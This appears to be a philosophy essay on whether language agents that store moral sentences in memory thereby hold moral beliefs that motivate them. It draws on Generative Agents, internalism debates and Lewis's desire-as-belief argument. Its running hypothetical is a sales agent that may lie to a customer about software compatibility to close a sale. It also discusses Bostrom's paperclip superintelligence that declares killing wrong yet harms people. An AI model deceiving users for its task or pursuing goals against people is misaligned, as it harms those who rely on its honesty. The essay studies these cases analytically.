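# Moral beliefs and moral motivation in language agents

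## What language agents store, and what moral motivation means

People who judge that they ought to do something usually feel some motivation to do it, and the motivation tends to change if they change their minds. Philosophers call this moral motivation, and they disagree over whether it is part of the judgment itself or comes from something else in the person, such as a desire to do right. Language agents are a new kind of case for this dispute. A language agent is a program that runs a large language model (a neural network that produces text in reply to text) in a loop with memory, planning and the means to act. Much of what steers the agent is ordinary sentences stored in a file, and some of these can be moral, such as "deceiving the user is wrong." It is an open question whether an agent that stores such a sentence has a moral belief, and whether that belief would move it to act.

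### How a language agent works

In *AI Wellbeing*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "language agents" to mean systems built much like the one Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) describe in *Generative Agents*. That system simulated a small town called Smallville, with 25 characters all run on the same language model, gpt-3.5-turbo. Each character began as a paragraph of description. John Lin's, for instance, said that he keeps a pharmacy, loves to help people and thinks his neighbour Sam is a kind man. The program split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a separate entry in John's memory, so the description of John and his memories were in the same list from the start.

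Park and colleagues call that list the memory stream. As a character moves about, the program adds an entry for whatever happens nearby ("The refrigerator is empty"), with the time it made the entry and the time it last retrieved it. The list soon outgrows the context window, the stretch of text a model can read before it answers, so the program has to choose. It scores every entry on three counts. Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the entry last came up. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program creates the entry: cleaning up a room gets a 2, asking a crush out on a date gets an 8. Relevance measures how close the entry's text lies to the present situation, once the program has turned both into strings of numbers. The program rescales each count to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up with equal weight:

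$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

The highest-scoring entries that fit go into the model's prompt. The others have no influence on that step.

Two other processes add entries to the same list. The first runs when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The program shows the model the latest 100 entries and asks which general questions they could answer, then retrieves the relevant memories and asks for conclusions. "Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification" entered Klaus's memory this way, with pointers to the entries that supported it. No person wrote that entry, and a general moral claim could be added in the same way. In the second process, the model plans each day in five to eight blocks, then breaks them into hours and then into stretches of five to fifteen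 minutes. At every step the program gives the model new observations and asks whether the character should carry on or react. The model answers with a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is checking her emails", which the game engine turns into movement.

Park and colleagues used only this setup and gave one character, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two game days the characters passed on invitations, one asked another to come as her date, and five turned up at the café on time. The researchers were measuring how believable the characters seemed to human judges, and noted in a footnote that the behaviour does not imply "genuine agency".

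Park and colleagues expected memory, planning and reflection to stay much the same as models improved, and in outline they have. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes current agents with two equations that would fit Smallville too:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input *x*. The language model π_θ, with trained parameters θ, produces an action *a* based on *x*, what the retrieval function *R* fetches from the memory *M*, and the current goals *g*. The function *U* then updates the memory using the action, the feedback *o* from the agent's surroundings, and any reward signal *r*.

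The main change since 2023 is in who controls *R* and *U*. Smallville used fixed rules. Later systems such as MemGPT give the model memory operations as tools and let it decide when to store something or search for it. More recently, researchers have used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by rewarding its successes, to train models to store, update and discard memories. Agents now also store more kinds of things. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a separate category for stored failures, rewards, workflows and skills that agents use to do better next time. They also ask whether a given memory is merely recalled or changes later behaviour. There is some evidence that memories do change behaviour in ordinary tasks. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark where later tasks depend on earlier sessions, completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when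 researchers replaced an agent that managed its memory with one that had only a long context window.

Stored sentences can also be lost. Many agents save space by summarising their history and then summarising the summaries. Du imagines a user who gives the instruction "never call the production database directly" on the first day, and notes that rare but critical details like this tend to vanish by the third round of compression. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but a moral rule that seldom comes up would tend to be lost in the same way.

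### Where a moral claim can sit

Suppose a company uses a language agent to sell software. The agent's memory contains the sentence "deceiving the user is wrong". Its task is to close a sale, but the customer will buy only if the product works with her current accounting system, which it does not. If the agent tells her that it does, she will buy it.

A moral claim that bears on this sale could be in any of three places. The company could write it into the instructions, the text the program gives the model each time it runs. It could be in the memory that the agent writes and reads as it works. Or training could have made the model tend to avoid deception, with no sentence saying so stored anywhere. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides the memory of language models in a similar way, into the context window, external storage and the model's parameters.

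An instruction is in the model's context at every step, whereas a memory affects the output only when the program retrieves it. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) expresses this formally, with written memory affecting an agent's output through the retrieval term and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. If the sales agent used Smallville's scoring rule, an entry that had not been accessed for a week would keep about 43% of its original recency value before rescaling, and under 3% after thirty days. The sentence about deception would then need high scores for importance and relevance to rank above recent notes on the customer's budget. If it ranked too low to be retrieved, the agent would write its reply as though the sentence were not there.

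Trained dispositions need no retrieval, but they are much harder to find. Han and colleagues describe external memory as easy to inspect and update, and memory in the parameters as hard on both counts. In Smallville, for example, the characters spoke too formally, even to their spouses. Park and colleagues attributed this to the underlying model's training to follow instructions. Nothing in the characters' memories called for formality. A trained reluctance to lie would likewise affect how a sales agent behaved, even if its memory were empty.

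The three places can also overlap. Smallville's opening descriptions were stored in memory but worked as instructions. Users could also address a character as its "inner voice", which made the character more likely to treat the message as a directive. When a user told John this way that he would run against Sam in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son. A sentence in memory has no effect until the model reads it, so its effect always depends partly on training. If the sales agent tells the customer the truth, we can't tell from that alone which of the three was responsible.

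### Belief, desire and being moved

Faraci and McPherson (2017), in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*, explain belief and desire with an example of two lists from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper buys groceries from a list, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his cart. If both lists include butter but the cart has none, the shopper should fetch some and the detective should correct her list. A belief is like the detective's list because it is supposed to match how things are. A desire is like the shopper's list because it tends to make things match it. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit".

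The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, holds that belief alone never motivates and that every motive includes a desire. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* described this as probably still the dominant view. Its opponents reply that believing it is right to keep a promise can be enough to motivate a person, either directly or by producing a new desire.

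The sales agent's sentence, "deceiving the user is wrong", is hard to classify. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard a declarative sentence in an agent's memory as the "best candidate" for a belief, and a sentence of the form "You desire that..." as the best candidate for a desire. By that standard, the agent believes that deceiving the user is wrong and, if its task is stored in the "You desire that..." form, desires to close the sale. It has no stored desire that the user not be deceived. Grammatically, the sentence resembles "The refrigerator is empty", which belongs on the detective's list. But most people would expect anyone who sincerely accepted it to treat it rather like an item on the shopper's list.

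A moral judgment is the state of sincerely taking an action to be right or wrong. Calling that state a moral belief implies that it can be true or false. Cognitivists hold that moral judgments are beliefs, while non-cognitivists hold that they are closer to desires and so would not look for them among an agent's beliefs.

In this literature, being motivated to do something means having some inclination to do it, even if one doesn't act on it. A man who thinks he ought to visit his aunt may feel inclined to go but stay at home because he wants to watch the football more. Similarly, if the sales agent lies to the customer, it may still have had some inclination to be honest that was outweighed by its goal of closing the sale. A single lie is therefore weak evidence that the agent lacks moral motivation. It would be stronger evidence if the agent lied just as readily when it had nothing to gain,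 because then there would be no sign that it was inclined to be honest.

### Internalism and externalism

Motivational internalism is the view that, necessarily, anyone who makes a moral judgment is motivated to some degree to act on it. Faraci and McPherson illustrate its appeal with an example from the philosopher Michael Smith. Smith and a friend are at home, expecting a charity collector, and the friend persuades him that he should contribute. When the collector knocks, we expect Smith to give, and if he doesn't, we want an explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. If he had only come to believe that he *could* help by giving, nobody would be puzzled if he kept his money.

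Internalists disagree about how strongly moral judgment is linked to motivation. Few, if any, now hold that moral judgment always outweighs other motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation*, most allow that stronger desires can override the motivation and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Conditional internalism is a still weaker view, on which the link holds necessarily only for people who meet some condition, such as being practically rational or psychologically normal.

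Motivational externalism denies that moral judgment and motivation are necessarily linked. Externalists hold that a moral judgment motivates only together with something else, such as a desire to do right. They can grant that people nearly always have it, but they think someone could lack it and still make the judgment. Their usual example is the amoralist, who seems to judge sincerely but is not moved at all.

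Internalism about motivation is easily confused with internalism about reasons, a separate doctrine whose best-known defender is Bernard Williams. Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if she could be motivated to do it, given her desires. His claim is about which reasons she has, whatever she judges. Applied to the sales agent, it would mean that the agent has no reason to be honest unless honesty could connect with something it already wants. Internalism about motivation, the doctrine at issue here, concerns whether an agent that judges deception wrong must be inclined against it. From this point on, "internalism" refers to that doctrine.

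Philosophers are divided between internalism and externalism. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgments are, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, 44.80% accepted or leaned towards externalism, and 16.74% gave some other answer, according to Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* These figures add up to slightly more than 100% because respondents could accept more than one view. Among all 1,429 philosophers who answered the question, internalism was slightly ahead, by 41.01% to 39.33%, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* page. Opinion on moral judgment itself is less evenly split, with 69.25% favouring cognitivism and 20.72% non-cognitivism in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

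### The argument from storage to motivation

The reasoning that would take the sales agent from a sentence in a file to an inclination against lying runs as follows.

1. The agent stores the claim that deceiving the user is wrong.
2. What the agent stores in this way, it believes. So it has a moral belief.
3. Necessarily, whoever has a moral belief is motivated to some degree to act on it.
4. So the agent is motivated to some degree not to deceive the user.

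The argument is valid, and its conclusion is modest, because an agent can have some moral motivation and still be moved more by the wish to close the sale. The first premise is uncontroversial, because it is only that the text is stored. People who think the stored claim already motivates the agent also accept the rest of the argument.

Premise 2 has two kinds of opponent. Some internalists accept premise 3 and use motivation as a test of moral belief. If the agent has no inclination against deceiving the user, they conclude that the sentence in its memory was never a moral belief. Dung reads internalism this way, as a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what an agent will do. On this view, evidence that the agent was moved in the right way could answer the objection to premise 2. Others reject premise 2 for every moral sentence because they hold that language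 agents have no moral beliefs at all. Evidence that an agent never lied would not by itself change their minds.

Externalists reject premise 3. They can grant that the agent believes deception is wrong and still deny that this belief implies anything about its motives. If the agent is inclined to be honest, they will look for whatever links its judgments to its actions, perhaps a goal in its instructions or a disposition from training.

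Premise 3 also assumes more than it seems to. Internalism is the view that moral *judgments* motivate, while the premise is that moral *beliefs* do. Anyone who combines internalism with the Humean theory has to explain how a belief could bring a motive with it. Many have concluded that it cannot, and so that moral judgments are not beliefs. On that view, the agent could believe every sentence in its memory without having made a moral judgment. A conditional internalist would also need the premise that the agent meets the condition, such as being psychologically normal, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a language agent.

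## The case that a stored moral claim is a belief that motivates

The second premise of the argument above, that an agent believes what it stores in this way, comes from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. They ask whether language agents have wellbeing, meaning whether things can go well or badly for them, and they discuss belief and desire because the main theories of wellbeing depend partly on an individual's mental life. They do not discuss moral sentences or moral motivation. Extending their argument to "deceiving the user is wrong", and from there to an inclination against lying, could fail even if they are right about belief.

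### What makes a sentence a belief

Their argument starts from how a program uses its files. A language agent's code determines which stored sentences reach the model and when, and in their view this gives each sentence its role. A sentence about how things are enters planning as information, while a sentence of the form "You desire that P" enters it as a goal. They therefore match the first kind with belief and the second with desire.

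They then check this proposal against the leading theories of belief. Dispositionalists think that to believe something is to have certain tendencies. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, which they quote, to desire P is to tend to act in ways that would bring P about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe P is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. Isabella's goal of holding a Valentine's party in Smallville fits this well, because once the program had passed it to the planning step, her conversations turned to invitations and to what her guests would like to do. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett attribute to a system whatever beliefs and desires make good sense of its behaviour, and it is hard to make sense of Isabella's conversations without mentioning the party.

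Neither of these theories specifies much about what has to be inside the believer, but representationalists require an inner representation with the right content and causal powers. Jerry Fodor's version has three conditions: the states can be true or false, they cause things, and the ordinary generalisations about belief and desire are mostly true of them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that sentences in a memory file qualify. Some representationalists hold that people think in an inner "language of thought", and on this account a language agent's language of thought is English.

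Language agents are less likely to count as believers on two other kinds of theory. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief partly consists in tendencies to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists define belief by the role psychology finds it to have in humans, and may deny that anything built so differently has beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that the appeal to experience explains anything the simpler theories cannot, and note that some philosophers regard psychofunctionalism as chauvinistic.

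If the argument shows that an agent can believe "The refrigerator is empty", nothing in it rules out the agent believing "Deceiving the user is wrong". A non-cognitivist would object that the second sentence cannot be true or false, but a cognitivist would not. So a cognitivist who accepts the argument should agree that the sales agent has a moral belief, provided the sentence plays the role of a belief when the agent plans.

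### The claim in the planning loop

Suppose the customer asks whether the software works with her accounting system, and the program retrieves the sentence about deception. The prompt now contains her question, a note that the product is incompatible with her system, the task of closing the sale, and the moral claim. The model writes a plan. Suppose also, with figures invented for illustration, that the model plans to lie in 40 runs out of 100 when the moral claim is missing from the prompt and in 10 out of 100 when it is there:

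$$P(\text{lie} \mid \text{task, facts, moral claim}) = 0.1 \;<\; P(\text{lie} \mid \text{task, facts}) = 0.4$$

A drop like this is not enough to show motivation, since almost any text added to a prompt changes the probabilities of what comes next. The effect resembles motivation because of how it would fit with everything else the agent stores. If the memory wrongly listed the product as compatible, the agent should tell the customer that it is, with or without the moral claim, because it would not be trying to deceive her. If the incentive to lie grew, the agent might lie in more than ten runs in a hundred, as people with scruples sometimes do when enough money is at stake. The moral claim should also lead the agent to look for other ways to make the sale, perhaps an export tool that would let the two programs share data.

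An agent that behaved like this would tend to act so that the user is not deceived, given its beliefs about her and the product. By Stalnaker's definition, that tendency is a desire that she not be deceived. So the sentence has the form of a belief but also functions in this agent as a desire, one that other goals can outweigh. The conclusion of the argument from storage to motivation requires no more than this. Finding out whether real agents behave this way takes experiments that delete or rewrite the claim.

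Chris Heathwood distinguishes being merely disposed to do something, as a person with a strange compulsion might be, from being genuinely attracted to it. Drawing on this distinction, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might count as attracted to an act if its disposition comes from reasoning towards its basic goals rather than from rote habit. A model that avoids lying purely because of its training seems closer to habit. An agent that retrieves a moral claim and weighs it while planning seems closer to attraction, but only if avoiding wrongdoing is, or serves, one of its basic goals.

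### Reversed and forgotten claims

In an online discussion of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's work on language agents, one reader objected that English words in a file need not have their English meanings. BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps its tasks in a queue. Someone could add a function that turns each task into its opposite before storing it and turns it back when the agent retrieves it. The agent would behave as before, but anyone who opened the file would find "Do not write a poem about existential risk" when the agent was about to write one. With the same function applied to its memory, the sales agent's file would contain "deceiving the user is not wrong" while the model still received the original claim.

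They replied that they had never meant the stored words to be read literally in every possible program. Each agent's code determines how to translate what the agent stores into beliefs or plans, and someone who knows the code can work out the translation. Under the reversing wrapper, a stored instruction not to write the poem amounts to a plan to write it.

This accounts for the wrapper, but it complicates the simple picture in which we learn what an agent believes by reading its memory. The wrapper is a few lines of code that anyone can inspect. But most of the processing of a stored sentence happens inside the language model, and the surrounding program doesn't show whether the model treats a moral sentence in its notes as a rule to follow, somebody else's opinion, or a detail about a character it is playing. In the last two cases, the correct translation might be "the company thinks deceiving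 the user is wrong" or "my character thinks deceiving the user is wrong", and the agent could believe either of those without having any moral beliefs.

A second difficulty is that, under Smallville's scoring rule, an agent could easily store a claim and never retrieve it. If the sentence about deception stays in memory unretrieved for a month while the agent lies whenever a lie would help, it seems odd to say the agent believes that lying is wrong.

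But people have many beliefs that they are not thinking about. Philosophers call these dispositional beliefs, and call the ones a person is currently thinking about occurrent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, with dispositional representations in the model's trained weights and occurrent ones in its activations, the temporary patterns of activity that a prompt produces. The distinction extends naturally to a memory file. The sentence about deception would be a dispositional belief while it was stored in the file and an occurrent one when the model processed it. The motive could be dispositional too, since the agent would be inclined against lying if the claim came up.

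How much this helps depends on when the agent would retrieve the claim. A man who misses a dental appointment may still have believed all week that it was on Tuesday, since he would have given the right day if anyone had asked. If no question or reminder could have brought it back to him, he had forgotten. In the same way, a sales agent whose program would retrieve the claim when a customer asked "are you being honest with me?" plausibly has the belief, though it surfaces too rarely to do her much good. If the program searched only the last hundred entries and the claim was older than that, she would be more like the man who had forgotten. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can accept this, because their argument rests on the causal role of stored sentences. But "stored" in premise 2 then has to mean something like "stored where the agent will find it when it matters".

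A related worry is that some claims are retrieved but affect behaviour erratically. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because slight changes in a prompt's wording can lead to very different behaviour. One answer they consider is that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. That may suit a chatbot that plays chess one day and writes poems the next, but it suits the sales agent less well, since the same memory carries over from one customer to another. On that view, an agent that thinks lying is wrong served the first customer, and a different agent with the same file served the second.

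### Where the desire comes from

A Humean can accept everything so far about belief and still object that something other than the sentence about deception must incline the agent against lying, since that sentence is a belief and not a desire in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's scheme. Neil Sinhababu's thesis *A treatise of humean nature* defends a strong version of the Humean view. On this version, the only mental states an action requires are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and reasoning can produce a new desire only if its premises already include one. The sales agent could reason from "deceiving the user is wrong" and "telling her it is compatible would deceive her" to "telling her it is compatible would be wrong". On Sinhababu's view, it could not reason from that conclusion to wanting to keep quiet unless it already wanted to avoid doing wrong.

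Stalnaker's definition raises the same problem, because it explains what a belief does by the desires it helps to satisfy. An agent whose only desire is to close the sale gets what it wants by lying, whether or not lying is wrong. Its belief that lying is wrong would make no difference to how it sold software, though it might affect what the agent said when asked about ethics. So if the stored claim does change how the agent sells, a follower of Stalnaker has a reason to look for a desire that links wrongness to what the agent wants.

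The desire could be in another file, perhaps as an instruction to behave ethically, but it is more likely to be in the model. Two agents could have identical memories but run on different models, one trained to be honest and the other trained to do the reverse of whatever it reads is right. A stored claim that lying is wrong would make the first agent less likely to lie and the second more likely. People can differ in this way too. If a kind person and a sadist both realise that a remark would hurt someone, the kind person holds back and the sadist makes it, and we would not say that the belief alone moved either of them.

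One reply is that the model is part of the agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex, and a desire in someone's cortex is that person's desire. This seems right, and it preserves the conclusion that the sales agent is inclined to be honest. But it gives up the reason offered for that conclusion, because the agent's motive would now depend on a trained desire that a different model might lack, as an externalist would expect.

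It is also unclear whether the model has any desires to contribute. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. Goldstein and Levinstein say that pretraining, fine-tuning, and the developer's and user's instructions jointly produce an agent's behaviour, with no clear hierarchy among the goals. They worry that the result may be a patchwork of competing dispositions rather than a coherent set of desires. They also point out that the agent's goals come from outside, from whoever wrote the prompt.

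The last point matters less than it may seem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini refuse to attribute beliefs and desires to a marionette because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. An agent would be a marionette if a manager dictated every reply it gave. But a company that writes "never deceive the user" into its agent's instructions has no thoughts about this customer or her accounting system. The agent works out for itself that telling her the product is compatible would be deceptive.

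The point about dispositions is more useful to the anti-Humean. If the model contributes no desire, only a tendency to go from "this would be wrong" to a plan without it, then it is not obvious that a desire helped the moral belief to motivate. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, needs a tendency to put the two together before she will conclude that the match is off, but that tendency is not a third belief. The anti-Humean can say that a tendency to avoid what one believes wrong is likewise not an extra desire, just part of what it takes to reason about what to do. The Humean will answer that a standing tendency to avoid wrongdoing is exactly what "desire" means. The disagreement then depends a good deal on how broadly one uses the word.

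### Beliefs that motivate by themselves

In *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988), the Humean side uses the word "desire" very broadly. Lewis, himself a Humean, begins with an example that his opponents might use. A philosophy department has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, if he got the job. It looks as though a belief about what is good has moved you against everything you desired.

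Lewis replies that desires can be warm or cold, and that nobody claimed only warm ones can move people. Your wish to have Neiss as a colleague is warm because you would enjoy it, while your desire to hire the best candidate is cold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly say they can conceive of an agent with Kantian moral desires, which would lead it to act out of duty without pleasure. So even if the sales agent has no feelings about honesty, it may still desire to be honest.

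So the anti-Humean has to say more than that people sometimes act against their feelings. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* mentions one option, the "besire", a single state that is both a belief and a desire. Such a state would belong on both of Anscombe's lists. A besire is fairly easy to imagine in Smallville, because everything goes into one list and how each entry is used depends on the model. The entry "Deceiving the user is wrong" could inform the model about deception and steer it away from deception in the same step.

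*Belief and Motivation* (2013) defends a different version, on which rationality requires people to be motivated to do what they believe they have most reason to do. They can meet this requirement by exercising their capacity for rational agency, without a separate desire. On this account, an agent could believe that it had most reason to be honest and still not be motivated, but it would then be irrational. To apply this to the sales agent, we would have to decide whether a model in a planning loop has the capacity for rational agency. We would also need the claim that wrongness gives the agent most reason to abstain, which the stored sentence does not contain. Internalists who treat motivation as a condition of having a moral belief at all demand more than either version.

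### Lewis's result

Lewis thought that he could refute one version of the anti-Humean view with mathematics. He used decision theory, which represents a rational agent's beliefs as credences, numbers from 0 to 1, and its desires as values. As he puts it in *Desire as belief II*, first published in 1996, our actions "serve our values according to our credences." Write *C* for credence, *V(A)* for how desirable the agent finds an act *A*, and *u(w)* for how much it values a complete way *w* that things might turn out. Then

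$$V(A) = \sum_w C(w \mid A)\, u(w)$$

so the desirability of *A* is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each of them is given *A*. Now let *G* be the proposition that *A* is good. The view that Lewis attacks, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, is that for every rational agent

$$V(A) = C(G)$$

In words, the agent wants to do *A* exactly as much as it is confident that *A* is good.

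A small example shows the problem. Suppose the agent gives *A* and *G* a credence of 0.5 each and treats them as independent, which gives four equally likely possibilities. Outcomes in which *G* is true have value 1, and the others have value 0. *G* is true in half of the possibilities in which the agent does *A*, so *V(A)* and *C(G)* are both 0.5, and the thesis holds at this point. Then the agent learns only that at least one of *A* and *G* is true.

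| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after learning "A or G" |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *G* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *A* without *G* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| *G* without *A* | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 |

The agent's credence in *G* has gone up to 2/3. But *G* is still true in half of the possibilities in which the agent does *A*, so *V(A)* is still 0.5. The agent has become more confident that the act is good but does not want to do it any more than before.

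The thesis would fail with different values too. Suppose the agent became certain of *A*. *V(A)* would stay the same, because it already depends only on the possibilities in which *A* is true, while the agent's credence in *G* would become what *C(G | A)* was before. For the thesis to hold both before and after, *V(A)* must equal both *C(G)* and *C(G | A)*, so these two must be equal in every rational state of mind. In the example both started at 0.5, but after the agent learned "*A* or *G*", *C(G)* was 2/3 and *C(G | A)* was 1/2.

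Lewis's 1988 proof was more complicated and allowed for evidence that shifts an agent's credences without making anything certain. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the thesis still fails if it is weakened to near-equality or proportion, because the gap between the two sides can be large. An agent that stuck to the thesis could not revise its beliefs by the standard rules.

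Lewis's result is compatible with moral beliefs sometimes motivating. In the sales agent's case, with *A* as telling the customer the truth, it would mean that the agent's inclination to be honest cannot in general *equal* its confidence that honesty is good, though an agent with that confidence could still usually be inclined to be honest. The result also matters to people other than Lewis's direct opponents. Robert Williams's *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010) credits Graham Oddie with observing that someone who thinks beliefs and desires are quite separate may still want a well-functioning person to desire things as much as she believes them good. Lewis's result suggests that such a match would be fragile, since a single piece of news could upset it.

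### Ways round the result

Many philosophers have tried to avoid Lewis's conclusion. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) prove a stronger version of it, then argue that the anti-Humean can escape by using causal decision theory. Lewis's formula measures how good it would be to learn that *A* is true, whereas causal decision theory measures how good things would be if the agent brought *A* about. Williams illustrates the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, Kennedy would probably have lived.

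In the example above, if doing *A* has no effect on whether *A* is good, the agent uses its current credence in *G*, which is 2/3 after the news, to work out what would happen if it did *A*. The value of doing *A* becomes 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3, so the thesis holds again.

Lewis had a reason for not measuring desire this way. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if she foresaw that you would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars behind. Causal decision theorists, including Lewis, say you should take both, because the million is already in the box or it isn't. Yet if you woke up the next day unable to remember what you did, you would hope you had taken only the closed box. Lewis concluded that causal decision theory gives the right choice, while the older formula measures what we desire. Byrne and Hájek find it strange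 to separate the two, and it is odd to say that someone wants *A* all things considered, could easily do *A*, and is rational not to.

Williams argues that the causal reply ultimately fails anyway. If an agent knows all the objective chances, or is certain how outcomes depend on its acts, its causal calculation uses ordinary conditional probabilities. A version of Lewis's argument then applies again, so "there's no shortcut through causalization." But Williams needs an agent that knows all this and is still unsure whether *A* is good, or a world in which the goodness of *A* is itself a matter of chance. Someone could deny that there is such an agent, on the grounds that knowing how outcomes depend on one's acts requires knowing the moral facts. The causal reply therefore seems to survive for now.

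Williams prefers to question Lewis's assumption that a rational agent could receive any proposition as its total new information. It is hard to imagine how a person would learn that either she will do *A* or *A* is good, without learning anything about which is true. Someone could type exactly that sentence into a language agent's memory, but the model might not then adjust its confidence in the way the table shows. Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents. A language agent that does not update by the standard rules is outside the proof, but it is also not a clear example of the rational agent that Desire-as-Belief was about.

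Other critics attack the proof more directly. In *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Campbell (2017) argues that it depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson reject the assumption that becoming certain of *A* leaves its desirability unchanged. But they find that versions of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, including the example above, fail even without that assumption.

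Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but change the thesis. Lewis requires *G* to be the same proposition whatever the agent's state of mind. If "good" works more like "here", so that the proposition it picks out depends partly on the agent's own beliefs and values, then *G* may change when the agent learns something, and the proof no longer applies. Lewis foresaw this and thought it "too easy", because the resulting thesis would no longer be about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit reply that being easy doesn't count against the solution, and that several established theories of ethics treat "right" in this way. For the sales agent, it would mean that the sentence in its memory could change its meaning when the agent's other notes changed, even if nobody edited the sentence.

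John Broome's solution, in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), keeps goodness fixed and proposes that a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. Broome shows that this is consistent with decision theory, and thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans alike should accept it. As Williams notes, it gives the anti-Humean what she wants if only beliefs about the goodness of complete outcomes need to motivate. But one would also like a belief such as "giving this money to charity is good" to motivate, and Broome's thesis is not enough for that. "Deceiving the user is wrong" is similarly a belief about a kind of act, so the agent would have to work out for itself how much worse the world would be if it deceived the user.

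## Internalism as a test for having moral beliefs

Suppose the sales agent's program retrieves "deceiving the user is wrong" before every reply, and the agent lies to customers anyway. It lies as readily when it has nothing to gain as when a sale depends on the lie, and it never looks for an honest alternative. Anyone who thinks that moral beliefs always motivate must either give up that view or deny that the agent has a moral belief.

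Motivational internalists hold that moral beliefs motivate, so they deny that the sales agent has a moral belief if it stores a moral claim but isn't moved by it. They reject the premise that the agent believes whatever it stores. Internalism is therefore a test for whether an agent has moral beliefs, and it can't give an agent a motive that it would otherwise lack.

### Would a superintelligence be moral?

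The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against expecting good behaviour from advanced AI, an expectation that internalism can seem to support. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people at almost everything) has the single goal of making paperclips, and turns all matter, including people, into paperclips.

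In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined several criticisms of that framework, including one based on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Dung sets out the argument as follows. If such truths exist and can be known, a superintelligence would know them. If internalism is also true, anyone who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, so a superintelligence would necessarily have some motivation to act morally. Häggström called the criticisms he examined "far from conclusive".

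The premises have many supporters. In the 2020 survey, metaethicists divided almost evenly over internalism, and 65.35% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so probably fewer people hold both internalism and realism than the separate results suggest. The argument also needs unconditional internalism, because a superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and a conditional internalist could then make no prediction about its motives.

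Dung grants the unconditional form and still rejects the argument, because on his reading internalism only settles what we can call a moral judgment. He imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist can accept that this might happen and insist only that the superintelligence wasn't making a moral judgment, which Dung says "is not comforting."

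Faraci and McPherson discuss the philosopher Jon Tresan's example of a "Tuesday belief", which is any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday. Necessarily, people have their Tuesday beliefs on Tuesdays, but nobody needs a psychological theory to explain this. "Moral judgment" could work the same way, as a name for certain beliefs that applies only while a motive accompanies them. If it does, we should stop using the name for the unmoved sales agent's beliefs, but the agent itself would be no different. Tresan (2009) argues that nobody has shown internalism to have the implications that its supporters and opponents usually attribute to it.

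The realist argument also requires the superintelligence to *know* that killing is wrong, and an internalist should be slow to grant this. Knowing that killing is wrong involves judging that it is, and on her view, judging it wrong involves being inclined against it. She would therefore have to establish that the superintelligence had this motive before crediting it with the knowledge. Intelligence alone might only enable it to predict, without error, what a perfectly wise person would call wrong. The online essay *the domain of orthogonality* quotes a passage that allows for this. Even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could be flawless at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty full comprehension requires.

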